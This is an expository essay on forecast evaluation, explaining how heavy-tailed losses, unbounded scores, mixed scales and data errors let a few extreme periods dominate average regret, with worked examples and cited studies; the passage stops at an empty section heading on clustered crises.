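# Heavy-Tailed Forecast Losses: How a Few Extreme Periods Dominate Average Regret

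## Losses, regret and heavy tails

Forecast evaluation is the branch of statistics that compares predictions with what later happened. Weather services, banks and forecasting tournaments mostly score each forecast by how badly it missed, average the scores over many forecasts, and prefer whoever has the lower average. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a review of the field, describes this procedure for competing probability forecasts.

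An average over forecast periods is easy to interpret when the values are of roughly similar size. When a few are hundreds of times larger than the rest, they can determine which forecaster ranks higher, almost regardless of the other periods, and a longer record helps much less than one would expect. Finance has many examples. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) lists asset returns, exchange-rate movements and measures of volatility among the quantities with extremes this large.

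### Losses

A loss is a number that measures how bad a forecast was, given the outcome. For a forecast of a quantity, the simplest loss is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 20 degrees has an absolute error of 3 if the temperature reaches 23, and of 10 if it reaches 30. The squared error is that distance multiplied by itself, which gives 9 and 100 in these two cases.

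For a forecast that consists of a probability, a common loss is the logarithmic score: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who puts 90% on rain loses 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it stays dry. At 99.9% the dry day costs 6.91, and at 100% the loss is infinite. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, go through five familiar scores for yes-or-no events and note that only the logarithmic one has no limit. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and it cannot exceed 1. (Choe and Ramdas flip the signs so that higher is better. Both conventions are in use, though most recent work takes lower as better.)

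A loss for probability forecasts is a proper score if its expected value is lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a Brier score of 0.21 from reporting 70% and a worse score of 0.25 from reporting 90%. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, states the general rule that for a true probability q, the lowest expected Brier score is q(1 − q), and only a report of q achieves it. Absolute error is not a proper score, because on the same 70% event an honest report has an expected error of 0.42, while claiming certainty lowers it to 0.30.

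### Experts, aggregators and regret

Météo-France, the French weather service, has several numerical models that predict tomorrow's temperature at a given station, plus statistically corrected versions of them. Each is an expert, meaning any single source of forecasts, human or model. An aggregator is a rule that combines the experts' forecasts into one. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) tests aggregators that take a weighted average of the experts' forecasts in each period, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Once the real temperature is known, the aggregator and every expert incur a loss, and the aggregator shifts weight towards the experts that did well.

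A weighted average of this kind always lies between the lowest and the highest expert forecast. If every expert is 10 degrees too warm, so is the aggregator, and no choice of weights could have prevented it. That is the reason for judging an aggregator by its regret, which is its own loss minus the loss of a comparator, the expert or benchmark that serves as the yardstick. Write ℓ_t(A) for the aggregator's loss in period t and ℓ_t(C) for the comparator's. Over T periods,

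$$\text{average regret} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(A)-\ell_t(C)\big].$$

A positive value means the aggregator did worse. The term in square brackets is a loss differential, the difference between two forecasters' losses in one period. The name applies to any pair of forecasters, so regret in a single period is one example.

Subtracting the comparator's loss removes less of a shared shock than one might hope. Suppose the aggregator predicts 20 degrees and the comparator 21. If the temperature turns out to be 22, the squared errors are 4 and 1, and the regret is 3. If it turns out to be 31, they are 121 and 100, and the regret is 21. The two forecasts differ by one degree in both cases, but a big surprise multiplies the disagreement. (With absolute error the regret would be 1 both times.)

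Regret also depends on the comparator. One option is a fixed benchmark, which the evaluator names before seeing the results. Pfitzner and colleagues use the National Blend of Models, the US National Weather Service's operational combination, as their fixed benchmark. Another option is the best expert in hindsight, sometimes called the oracle by forecasters, which is the expert with the lowest total loss at the end of the record. Nobody could have known at the start which expert that would be. Regret against the best expert equals the largest of the regrets against the individual experts, so this comparator is the more demanding standard. Theorists like this comparator because for some aggregators they can prove, under conditions on the losses, that average regret against the best expert falls to zero or below as the record grows.

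When losses are very uneven, a single period can change which expert is best in hindsight, and therefore the benchmark used to measure regret. Suppose two experts have squared errors that add up to 60 and 75 over 30 days, and an aggregator has a total of 63. The first expert is the best, and the aggregator's total regret against it is +3. On day 31 the weather changes, and the first expert misses by 7 degrees, the second by 4 and the aggregator by 5. The totals are now 109, 91 and 88, so the second expert is the best in hindsight and regret against it is −3. With a fixed benchmark, day 31 could have changed only the aggregator's regret, but here it also changed the expert against which that regret is measured.

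### Average regret and expected regret

The average regret of a record measures how the aggregator did against the comparator over past periods. Most people who compute it want to know how the aggregator would do in the long run. That long-run mean is the expected regret, which nobody observes directly. Choe and Ramdas define this distinction precisely for any two forecasters. Before each outcome there is an expected loss differential, which depends on the true chances of the possible outcomes, and the quantity of interest is the average of these differentials over the periods. The evaluator sees only the differentials that the actual outcomes produced. Their average is an unbiased estimate of that quantity, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many repetitions of the same record.

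Statistical tests and much of the theory concern expected values. The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test of whether two forecasters are equally good, has the null hypothesis that their expected loss differential is zero (Iacone, 2024). In *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) likewise define regret as an expectation. Their best expert is the one with the lowest expected total loss, so a single extreme outcome cannot change which expert is the comparator.

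Even when losses are bounded, it can take many observations to tell which forecaster is better on average. Choe and Ramdas compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They used the Brier score, so no single game could change the total difference in scores by more than 1. Using a method that accounts for checking the results after every game, they could conclude that the betting odds were better on average only from about the 10,000th game on.

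Unbiasedness also doesn't guarantee that an estimate from a short record will be close to the true value. Suppose an aggregator making weekly forecasts normally beats its comparator by 1, but in any given week has a 1 in 200 chance of doing worse by 300. Its expected regret is 0.995 × (−1) + 0.005 × 300, or about +0.5, so it is the worse forecaster in the long run. A one-year record has a 77% chance of containing no bad week, in which case the average regret is exactly −1. If there is one bad week, the average jumps to about +4.8. No one-year average is near +0.5, and most have the wrong sign, even though the estimate is unbiased.

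### Heavy tails and the tail index

In that example every bad week costs the same. Real losses come in all sizes, and what matters is how quickly the larger sizes become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of very large values falls off slowly, roughly as a power of their size:

$$P(X > x) \approx x^{-\kappa}.$$

The exponent κ is the tail index, and a smaller κ means a heavier tail. Doubling the threshold x divides the chance of a loss above it by 2^κ, whatever the starting value of x. With κ = 2, a loss above 200 is a quarter as likely as a loss above 100, and a loss above 2,000 is a quarter as likely as one above 1,000. The formal definition in Frederiksen and colleagues adds a factor that changes very slowly with x and gives the positive and negative tails separate weights. The separate weights are useful for regret because an aggregator can have rare extreme losses without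 comparable rare gains.

For a normal distribution, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the chance of a value more than 3 standard deviations above the mean as 0.00135, and more than 6 as 9.86 × 10⁻¹⁰. Doubling the distance makes the event about 1.4 million times rarer, compared with 8 times rarer under a power law with κ = 3. If both distributions give the same chance of exceeding the nearer threshold and there is one forecast a day, values exceed the farther threshold on average about every 16 years under the power law and about every 2.8 million years under the normal distribution.

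The tail index also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. We can sort the possible losses into bands of 100 to 200, 200 to 400, 400 to 800 and so on. Losses in each band are twice as large as in the band before and 2^κ times as rare, so each band adds 2^(1−κ) times as much to the mean as the one before. When κ is above 1, these contributions shrink and their sum is finite. When κ is below 1, they grow and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared losses, so the multiplier becomes 2^(2−κ), and the variance is infinite when κ is below 2.

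The choice of loss function can determine whether losses have finite variance. Frederiksen and colleagues point out that if forecast errors have tail index κ, squared errors have index κ/2. Errors with κ = 3 have finite variance, but their squares have κ = 1.5 and therefore infinite variance.

Any actual record of losses has a finite variance, but when the underlying variance is infinite, the measured variance never settles. It drifts down for a while, then jumps when a new largest loss arrives. No real loss follows a power law all the way to infinity. Temperatures have physical limits, and a forecaster who never goes beyond 99.9% confidence cannot lose more than 6.91 on the logarithmic score. The index then describes the range of sizes that the record can plausibly reach. If the ceiling is far above the typical loss, an average over a few hundred periods behaves much as it would with no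 ceiling.

A short record of heavy-tailed losses can look steady because more periods fall within one standard deviation of the mean than under a normal distribution. The share is 68% for a normal distribution, and *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* puts it at between 75% and 95% for tails as heavy as those of financial markets.

The cost appears in how slowly the average settles. With normally distributed values, halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many periods. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, gives the corresponding rule for the stable distributions, which are what sums of infinite-variance values tend towards: the typical deviation of a sum of n values grows as n^(1/κ). It follows that halving the error of the average takes 8 times as many periods when κ = 1.5, and 64 times as many when κ = 1.2. (The paper also contains a more striking figure,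 that 543 values from a pure power law with κ = 3 are needed to match 30 normal ones. That number comes from a rough approximation and is too high. The variance is finite at κ = 3, and a direct calculation from it shows that 114 values are enough by the paper's own criterion, the mean absolute error of the average.)

When an aggregator's average regret is unusually high, the most likely explanation under light tails is that many periods were somewhat worse than normal, whereas under heavy tails it is that one period was terrible. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020), a study of how groups estimate quantities, calls this heavy-tailed pattern the catastrophe principle. Taleb's book illustrates it with pairs of strangers. Two people whose heights add up to 4.1 metres are most likely both about 2.05 metres tall, but two people with a combined wealth of $36 million most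 likely have about $35,999,000 and $1,000.

Average regret over a long record mostly reflects the aggregator's quality if losses have a modest ceiling or κ is well above 2. With heavier tails, it may instead reflect a few extreme periods, those with a loss or loss differential many times the typical size. For κ between 1 and 2, expected regret exists, but the average over a realistic record may be far from it and may even have the opposite sign. For κ below 1, there is no finite expected regret to estimate. Evaluators still have reason to consider the extreme periods, because failing rarely but very badly is a real defect, and those periods may be the only evidence of it.

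## Where very large losses come from

No forecast can do better than an error of zero, but there is usually no limit to how far one can miss. *Tales from tails* (Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos, 2019) gives this as the reason forecast errors are skewed to the right, with outliers determining how strongly. The outliers can come from the quantity being forecast, the formula that turns a miss into a loss, the way an evaluator combines several series, or mistakes in the data.

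### Heavy-tailed outcomes and squared errors

Share prices, exchange rates and electricity prices sometimes jump by far more than any forecaster expects. Suppose evening electricity normally costs about €80 per megawatt-hour, but a power plant fails and the price rises to €1,500. A forecast of €70 misses by €1,430 and a forecast of €90 misses by €1,410, so forecasting skill makes little difference. Over a long record, these errors have the same tail index as the outcomes. For stock returns, Frederiksen and colleagues cite a "cubic law", meaning a tail index of 3. Some emerging-market currencies may have heavier tails. Standard confidence intervals for the tail index of their returns include values below 2, so the variance may be infinite.

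Absolute error leaves the tail index unchanged. The halving under squared error comes about because a squared error is above x exactly when the error itself is larger than √x:

$$P(e^2 > x) = P(|e| > \sqrt{x}) \approx (\sqrt{x})^{-\kappa} = x^{-\kappa/2}.$$

Squaring a variable halves its tail index, and the squared error of a volatility forecast involves squaring twice. Analysts calculate realised volatility, a measure of how much a price moved during a day, by adding up squared returns over short intervals. If returns have a tail index of 3, realised volatility should therefore have an index of 3/2. Forecasts that fail to anticipate its largest values have errors with the same index, and squaring those errors lowers it to 3/4, as Frederiksen and colleagues point out.

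With an index below 1, the expected loss does not exist. The average loss over a finite record tends to grow roughly as the cube root of the number of periods, so a record eight times as long has about twice the average loss, even if the forecaster is no worse. With absolute error, the index would have stayed at 3/2 and the expected loss would exist, though the variance would still be infinite.

### Scores without an upper limit

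The logarithmic score can assign a very large loss to a yes-or-no forecast, even though the outcome itself cannot be extreme. If the forecast gave probability p to the actual outcome, the loss is −ln p, which is 0.7 at p = 0.5, 6.9 at p = 0.001, 13.8 at one in a million and infinite at p = 0. Forecasters whose probabilities match the actual frequencies rarely incur very large losses, because events they give a 1-in-1,000 chance happen about once in 1,000 times. Their chance of a loss above 6.9 is at most 1 in 1,000, and of a loss above 13.8 at most one in a million. Frequent very large logarithmic losses therefore point to overconfidence or wrongly recorded outcomes.

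The forecasting platform Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithmic score and prevents infinite losses by restricting what forecasters can enter. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, predictions on yes-or-no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%. On questions about a number or a date, forecasters submit a probability density, and Metaculus adds 0.01 to it everywhere, so no outcome within the question's range has a density close to zero.

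Scores are still very lopsided with these limits in place. A forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability gets 0 on the platform's Baseline score. On a yes-or-no question, the best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897. The median score was +17 as of November 2023, so one worst-possible score cancels about 53 median scores.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets much wider limits, keeping probabilities between 0.000001 and 0.999999, which allows losses of up to 13.8. The choice matters for AI agents because their stated confidence can get stuck at the extremes, and each failure then produces a loss close to the maximum.

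Some caps also reward dishonest forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, examines a floor that raises the probability of the actual outcome to 0.001 if it was lower, but doesn't limit probabilities near 1. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 99.95% chance does better by claiming 100%, because the loss falls to exactly 0 if the event happens and is 6.9 with either forecast if it doesn't. Claiming certainty also lowers the expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of being wrong below about 0.27%. Limits at both ends, like those on Metaculus, remove this incentive because no forecast can score better than one of 99.9%.

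The Brier score needs no cap because it cannot exceed 2, even with many possible outcomes. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark for language models described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), uses it. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, to compare 12 models with prediction-market prices at 797 points in the life of 230 events. The best model scored 0.546, against 0.498 for the market. One of the 797 points can move an average by at most 0.0025, far too little to explain the gap. The drawback of this stability is that the Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast at 99.9% and a wrong forecast at 99.9999% almost equally.

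### Mixed scales and small denominators

Evaluators who average over countries, products or markets can produce extreme losses by mixing large series with small ones, even when nothing unusual has happened in any of them. Suppose 31 countries have 1,000 new infections a week and one has 100,000, and every forecast is 10% too high. The error is 100 in each of the 31 countries and 10,000 in the largest, which accounts for 76% of the total loss.

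*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths for 32 European locations. Its main measure was the weighted interval score, which extends absolute error to forecasts that give a range of possible values. The score rose almost in proportion to the number that a model predicted, so large countries and the peaks of waves dominated the averages. Missing a peak therefore worsened a model's average score much more than missing the start of a new wave, when case numbers were still low.

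Some epidemiologists defend this weighting, arguing that large outbreaks matter most for public health. Bosse and colleagues respond that it gives little credit for predicting an upswing, and they recommend scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale as well. I doubt either weighting is correct in general, since the right choice depends on what the forecasts are for.

Dividing each error by the outcome makes errors comparable across large and small series, but it can produce huge percentage errors when outcomes are close to zero. A forecast of 105 for an outcome of 100 is off by 5%, while a forecast of 5 for an outcome of 0.1 misses by about the same amount but is off by 4,900%. Percentage errors can therefore have a heavy tail even when the outcomes don't. If an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, one divided by that outcome exceeds x with probability 1/x, so it has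 a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. Spiliotis and colleagues report that researchers generally agree percentage errors are highly inadvisable.

Dividing by the error of a simple baseline has the same weakness, because the baseline is sometimes almost exactly right by luck. Suppose a model has errors of 5 and 2 on two days, and the baseline has errors of 10 and 0.1. The daily ratios are 0.5 and 20, which average 10.25, so the model looks about ten times worse than the baseline. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a live benchmark of electricity forecasts for six European market zones, adds up the errors before dividing. In the example, this gives 7/10.1, or 0.69, so the model does better than the baseline.

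Logarithmic scales can also produce large losses when counts are near zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so evaluators first add a small constant to forecasts and outcomes. If the constant is 0.001, forecasting one case when there are none gives a loss of 6.9, while forecasting 110,000 cases when there are 100,000 gives a loss of only 0.1. When Bosse and colleagues tried this constant, the smallest locations received the most weight. A constant of 1 reduces the loss in the first example to 0.7.

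### Data errors and revisions

Recording errors are common enough to matter. In the COVID-19 data, Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the weekly observations, nearly all because the organisers of the forecasting project had marked them as anomalies. They also removed a few forecasts that were wildly out of line with the data. These made up less than 0.2% of any model's forecasts but had an excessive influence on its average score. (They did this only to make their illustration clearer, and say that a regular evaluation should normally count such forecasts.)

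Genov and colleagues report that their software misread a Danish forecast of electricity demand on ten occasions. The forecast ended at about 11:00 with a zero, and the software took demand to be zero for the rest of the day. They voided those demand forecasts but scored the price forecasts unchanged, although the same false zeros had reached the price models. The benchmark also checks for revised outcomes until the third day after delivery and rescores a day if the revision exceeds 0.5% of that day's energy.

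A few wrong records do much more damage when the score is unbounded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that when some outcomes are recorded wrongly, reporting the true probability no longer gives the best expected logarithmic score, and that limiting extreme probabilities helps. Suppose 1% of records are wrong and an event has a true chance of 99.9%. A forecaster who reports 99.9% has an expected loss of 0.077, about nine-tenths of which comes from the wrong records. A forecaster who reports 98.9%, the chance that the event is recorded as having happened, has an expected loss of 0.060.

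The right response to an extreme loss depends on its cause. Price spikes will happen again, so an estimate of expected regret has to include them, and deleting them makes a forecaster look safer than it is. If the loss comes from one very large country or a denominator near zero, the evaluator should change the measure or the weights, preferably before seeing the results. A loss caused by a wrongly recorded outcome isn't evidence about the forecasters, so the evaluator should correct the outcome and rescore everyone, or drop the period for everyone if the true value is lost. A forecaster's own typing error should still count, because anyone relying on the forecast would have received the wrong number.

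### When a shared shock cancels

An extreme loss affects regret only to the extent that the comparator avoided it. With absolute error, two forecasters' losses cannot differ by more than their forecasts do. On the evening when electricity cost €1,500, the forecasts of 70 and 90 both had losses above 1,400, but the loss differential was only 20. Under absolute error, heavy-tailed outcomes can therefore produce heavy-tailed loss differentials only if the forecasts are sometimes very far apart.

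Under squared error, the shock multiplies the disagreement, as it did with the two temperature forecasts of 20 and 21 degrees. For forecasts a and b and an outcome y,

$$(y-a)^2-(y-b)^2 = 2(b-a)\left(y-\frac{a+b}{2}\right).$$

For the same evening, the loss differential is 2 × 20 × 1,420, or 56,800, while each forecast's own loss is about 2 million. The differential is linear in the outcome, so if the forecasts stay a fixed distance apart, it has the same tail index as the outcome, whereas the squared errors have half that index. If the outcome has a tail index of 3, the squared errors have infinite variance but their differential has finite variance.

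The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores depends only on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' Peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. If every forecaster gave 1% to something that then happens, each has a logarithmic loss of 4.6 and a Peer score of 0. A forecaster gets the worst possible Peer score, −691, only if they give 0.1% to the actual outcome and everyone else gives it 99.9%.

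Cancellation is less reliable when the forecasts themselves have heavy tails. Volatility forecasts usually build on past volatility, so two methods can disagree most when volatility is extreme. Both factors in the formula above are then large, and the tail index of the loss differential can fall back towards 3/4. Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, estimated tail indices for loss differentials in earlier comparisons of such forecasts and found them mostly below 2. Frederiksen and colleagues note that the working paper behind these results also reported values below 1 under squared error.

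The paper's own example uses the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025. Two methods each forecast the threshold that the day's return had a 5% chance of falling below. One used the previous 500 days of returns, and the other was a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of volatility after every new return. The loss was 0.05 times the distance between the return and the forecast when the return was above the forecast, and 0.95 times that distance when it was below.

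The loss differential had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and the 500-day method did worse on about 86% of the most extreme days. With this loss function, the differential cannot exceed 0.95 times the gap between the two thresholds, so the extremes must have come on days when the thresholds were far apart. These days most plausibly fell in turbulent periods, when the GARCH threshold had moved and the 500-day threshold had barely begun to move.

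## How a few periods decide an average

In an average, one period with a loss of 40 counts as much as 40 periods with a loss of 1. In a hypothetical example, an aggregator A combines two experts, B and C, over 100 periods, of which 97 are ordinary and 3 are crises. The losses of A, B and C each depend only on whether the period is ordinary or a crisis.

| | A (aggregator) | B (expert) | C (expert) |
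|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in each of 97 ordinary periods | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Loss in each of 3 crises | 40 | 25 | 60 |
| Total loss | 217 | 191.4 | 267.3 |
| Average loss | 2.17 | 1.914 | 2.673 |

A's losses are close to those of an equal mix of the two experts. C is slightly better than the others in ordinary periods and far worse in crises, while B is the opposite.

A beats B in 97 of the 100 periods, and each of those periods lowers A's total regret by 0.2, for a reduction of 19.4. The other three periods are crises, each of which raises it by 15, for an increase of 45. A's total regret is therefore +25.6, or an average of +0.256 per period, so A did worse than B over the record.

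Removing one crisis lowers the average to +0.107 over the remaining 99 periods. Removing two lowers it to −0.045, and A comes out ahead. The sign of the average therefore depends on two periods out of 100. No period has a regret near +0.256, because every period's regret is either −0.2 or +15.

### Crises also choose the comparator

So far we have measured A's regret against B, but an evaluator could instead measure it against the best expert in hindsight. Over the whole record, the best expert is still B, with a total loss of 191.4 compared with C's 267.3, so A's regret is still +0.256. If we leave out the crises, C is the best expert, and A's regret against it is +0.1 per period.

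A single crisis is enough to put B ahead of C. C's loss in the crisis is 35 higher than B's, while C's advantage of 0.3 per ordinary period adds up to only 29.7 over the other 99 periods.

Evaluators who remove extreme periods before averaging can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same losses, depending on when they pick the best expert. One who picks the best expert on the full record and then drops the three crises compares A with B, gets −0.2, and concludes that A beat the best expert. One who drops the same crises first and then picks the best expert compares A with C, gets +0.1, and concludes that A did not beat it.

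I don't think either order is obviously right. The first compares A with an expert whose whole advantage lay in the periods the evaluator removed, and the second with an expert whose whole weakness lay there. Naming the comparator in advance settles the order, but the result can still depend on the crises. With C as the fixed comparator, A's average regret is −0.503 on the full record and +0.1 without the crises.

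### The record as a sample

Suppose the 100 periods are a sample from a longer process in which each period independently has a 3% chance of being a crisis. A's expected regret against B is 0.97 × (−0.2) + 0.03 × 15, or +0.256. This equals the average in the record because the record contains exactly the expected number of crises. Other samples could contain more or fewer.

| Crises in 100 periods | Probability | Average regret against B | Best expert in hindsight | Average regret against the best expert |
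|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −0.200 | C | +0.100 |
| 1 | 15% | −0.048 | B | −0.048 |
| 2 | 23% | +0.104 | B | +0.104 |
| 3 | 23% | +0.256 | B | +0.256 |
| 4 or more | 35% | +0.408 or more | B | +0.408 or more |

If a record contains at most one crisis, A looks better than B although A is worse in the long run. The probability of such a record is about 0.19. If the record contains no crisis, the three forecasters rank in the reverse of their true order, with C looking best and B worst.

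In the last column, regret against the best expert falls when the first crisis arrives, even though A handles crises worse than B. This happens because the first crisis hurts C even more than A, so B replaces C as the comparator. A's weakness in crises shows in the regret only from the second crisis on.

Shorter records are mostly less reliable. The chance that A looks better than B is 47% with 25 periods, 22% with 50, 6% with 200 and 2% with 300. But the chance doesn't fall steadily. It is 10% with 75 periods, because a single crisis just outweighs the 74 ordinary periods, and rises to 30% with 80, because a single crisis is no longer enough.

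These figures assume that the evaluator knows the crisis probability. A is worse than B in the long run if that probability exceeds 0.2/15.2, or about 1.3%. With three crises in 100 periods, the usual exact 95% confidence interval for the probability is 0.6% to 8.5%. Expected regret over that range runs from −0.11 to +1.10, so the record doesn't establish which forecaster is better. The 97 ordinary periods add little information because regret is −0.2 in every one of them.

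*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves a general version of this point for forecasts of extreme thresholds, such as the level that a day's return has a 2.5% chance of falling below. On most days the return stays above both forecasters' thresholds. The loss differential then depends only on the two forecasts, so anyone could have calculated it the day before. The comparison therefore depends on the exceedances, the days when the return falls below at least one of the thresholds. A well-calibrated forecast at the 2.5% level has about six exceedances in a year of 250 trading days.

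As exceedances become rarer, comparing forecasts takes more days but roughly the same number of exceedances. In one simulation, Coelho compared a correct forecast range with one that was too narrow. The median number of outcomes outside the narrow range needed to show that it was worse stayed between 191 and 237, whether the ranges were meant to cover 80% of outcomes or 99.5%. The theoretical minimum holds even when outcomes are bounded, so rarity makes comparisons difficult even without heavy tails, which add to the difficulty.

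### Short records flatter exposed forecasters

A short record usually overstates the skill of a forecaster that does well in ordinary periods and badly in crises. Coelho found signs of this in real data from seven stock indices between 2000 and 2026, using six standard risk models. Each model forecast the threshold that returns should fall below on 2.5% of days, and the average return on those days. In 250-day windows, 73% of the statistically significant differences between models favoured the one that predicted milder losses.

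That alone doesn't prove that short windows mislead, because the less conservative model also won 67% of the significant comparisons over the full period. A better check is whether the result of a window agrees with the ranking on all the other days. The other days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results in favour of the less conservative model, against 6.9% of those in favour of the more conservative one. Few independent windows lie behind this gap of 11.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval for it runs from 1.7 to 19.7. (The significance test itself contributes to the problem, for reasons that belong with the theory of such tests.)

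The same pattern appears when losses vary continuously in size. If a distribution has a long tail of large losses, most losses are below the mean. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates the share below the mean for several distributions. For a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed, the share is 69% if that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 and 84% if it is 2. For a power law with a tail index of 1.15, the share is more than 90%.

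Averaging over many periods weakens this effect but may not remove it. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, simulated records of 1,000 values from a power law with κ = 1.25. About 80% of the records had an average below the true mean. The average is still an unbiased estimate, because a few of the remaining records contain values large enough to make up the difference. However, an evaluator usually has only one record, and its average is probably below the true mean.

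For regret, the direction of the error depends on which side has the rare large losses. A short record usually understates the aggregator's regret if the aggregator has them and overstates it if the comparator does. For example, A's regret against C is +0.1 in a record without crises but −0.503 in the long run. When extreme losses are equally common and equally large on both sides, the average is just as noisy but doesn't typically err in one direction.

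### The largest value's share of the total

The maximum-to-sum ratio, the largest loss divided by the total loss, is a simple measure of how much a single period dominates a record. If 100 losses are equal, the ratio is 1%. For A's losses in the invented record, it is 40/217, or 18%, and the three crises together make up 55% of the total loss.

Regret can be negative, so gains and losses partly cancel in the total, which makes a period's share of that total hard to interpret. One crisis accounts for 15/25.6, or 59%, of total regret, and all three crises account for 176%. With absolute values in the numerator and denominator, one crisis accounts for 15/64.4, or 23%.

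How the ratio behaves as a record grows depends on the tail index. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, collects the main results for independent losses that are never negative:

- The ratio falls to zero as the record grows if the mean is finite, and only then.
- If κ is below 1, the total divided by the largest loss has a long-run average of 1/(1 − κ). For κ = 3/4, the value that theory suggests for squared errors of volatility forecasts, the total is on average only four times the largest loss, however long the record.
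- If κ is above 1, the expected ratio is approximately the expected maximum divided by the expected total.

Nguyen's own contribution is a proof that, in long records, a heavier tail always gives the largest loss a larger share.

For a pure power law with κ above 1, the expected maximum divided by the expected total is approximately

$$\Gamma\!\left(2-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right)\,n^{\frac{1}{\kappa}-1},$$

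where n is the number of periods. The first factor, a value of the gamma function, always lies between 0.88 and 1, so the second does nearly all the work.

Taleb derives the same expression for the share of the true mean that comes from losses larger than any in the record so far. The next loss has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the largest yet, and if it is, it is the maximum of n + 1 losses. Such losses therefore contribute to the mean an amount equal to the expected maximum of n + 1 losses divided by n + 1. Dividing that amount by the mean gives almost exactly the expected maximum divided by the expected total.

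| Tail index κ | Unseen share of the mean, 100 periods | 1,000 periods | 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 43% | 29% | 20% |

With κ = 1.2, more than two-fifths of the expected loss comes, on average, from events worse than any in a 100-period record, so further analysis of that record cannot recover that part of the loss.

The measured concentration of losses also tends to be lower than the true concentration. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, studied the share of the total that comes from the largest 1% of values. For a power law with κ = 1.1, the true share is 66%. The average measured share was only 41% in simulated samples of 1,000 values, and still only 61% in samples of 100 million. The bias becomes small as κ approaches 2. So when tails are very heavy, a modest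 measured concentration is poor evidence that no single period could dominate.

Under the catastrophe principle, an unusually high total is usually due to a single value. According to *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021), the principle holds for heavy-tailed losses with a finite mean but fails when κ is below 1. The invented record has three equal crises, so its losses are more evenly spread than those in most power-law samples.

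### How slowly the average settles

The size of the largest loss also explains why averages converge so slowly. If the chance of a loss above x is x^(−κ), a record of n periods contains on average n × x^(−κ) losses above x. That number equals one when x = n^(1/κ), so the largest loss is typically of about this size. For κ between 1 and 2, the error of the total is of the same order as its largest term. Dividing by n gives the error of the average:

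$$\text{typical error} \;\propto\; \frac{n^{1/\kappa}}{n} = n^{\frac{1}{\kappa}-1}.$$

With finite variance the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), which is what the formula gives at κ = 2. As κ approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and extra periods barely help. Frederiksen and colleagues prove the rate for loss differentials that depend on one another over time, provided that the dependence fades fast enough and that very long runs of extremes are rare. (Their result allows a further factor that changes very slowly with n.)

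Halving the error requires a record 2^(κ/(κ−1)) times as long, which gives the earlier factors of 8 at κ = 1.5 and 64 at κ = 1.2. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times the data if the variance is finite, 1,000 times at κ = 1.5 and a million times at κ = 1.2.

In the invented record, the loss differential takes only two values, so its variance is finite. The standard error of A's average regret against B is about 0.26 after 100 periods, as large as the expected regret, and about 0.13 after 400. If crisis sizes instead followed a power law, and the typical error after 100 periods were again 0.26, reducing it to 0.13 would take 800 periods at κ = 1.5 and 6,400 at κ = 1.2. For weekly forecasts, 400, 800 and 6,400 periods are about 8, 15 and 123 years.

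The formula n^(1/κ−1) describes long records, and averaging over short ones can reduce error even less. For normally distributed values, an average over 100 periods has 10% of the typical error of a single value. For a pure power law with κ = 1.5, the formula gives 22%, but the tables in Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* imply about 29%. For κ = 3 they imply about 15%, so even when the variance is finite, the error after 100 periods can be larger than in the normal case.

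*Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) proves that no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−α/(1+α)) across all distributions for which the mean of |X|^(1+α) is finite, with α between 0 and 1. If κ = 1 + α, this rate is n^(1/κ−1), the same as for the ordinary average. Robust estimators can reduce the risk of a very large error, but they cannot improve the guaranteed rate.

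Under the stronger assumption that losses follow an exact power law, an evaluator could estimate κ from all the data and calculate the mean from it, which is faster. But the result then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail beyond the largest observed loss, where there are no data to check it.

### Crises that come in clusters

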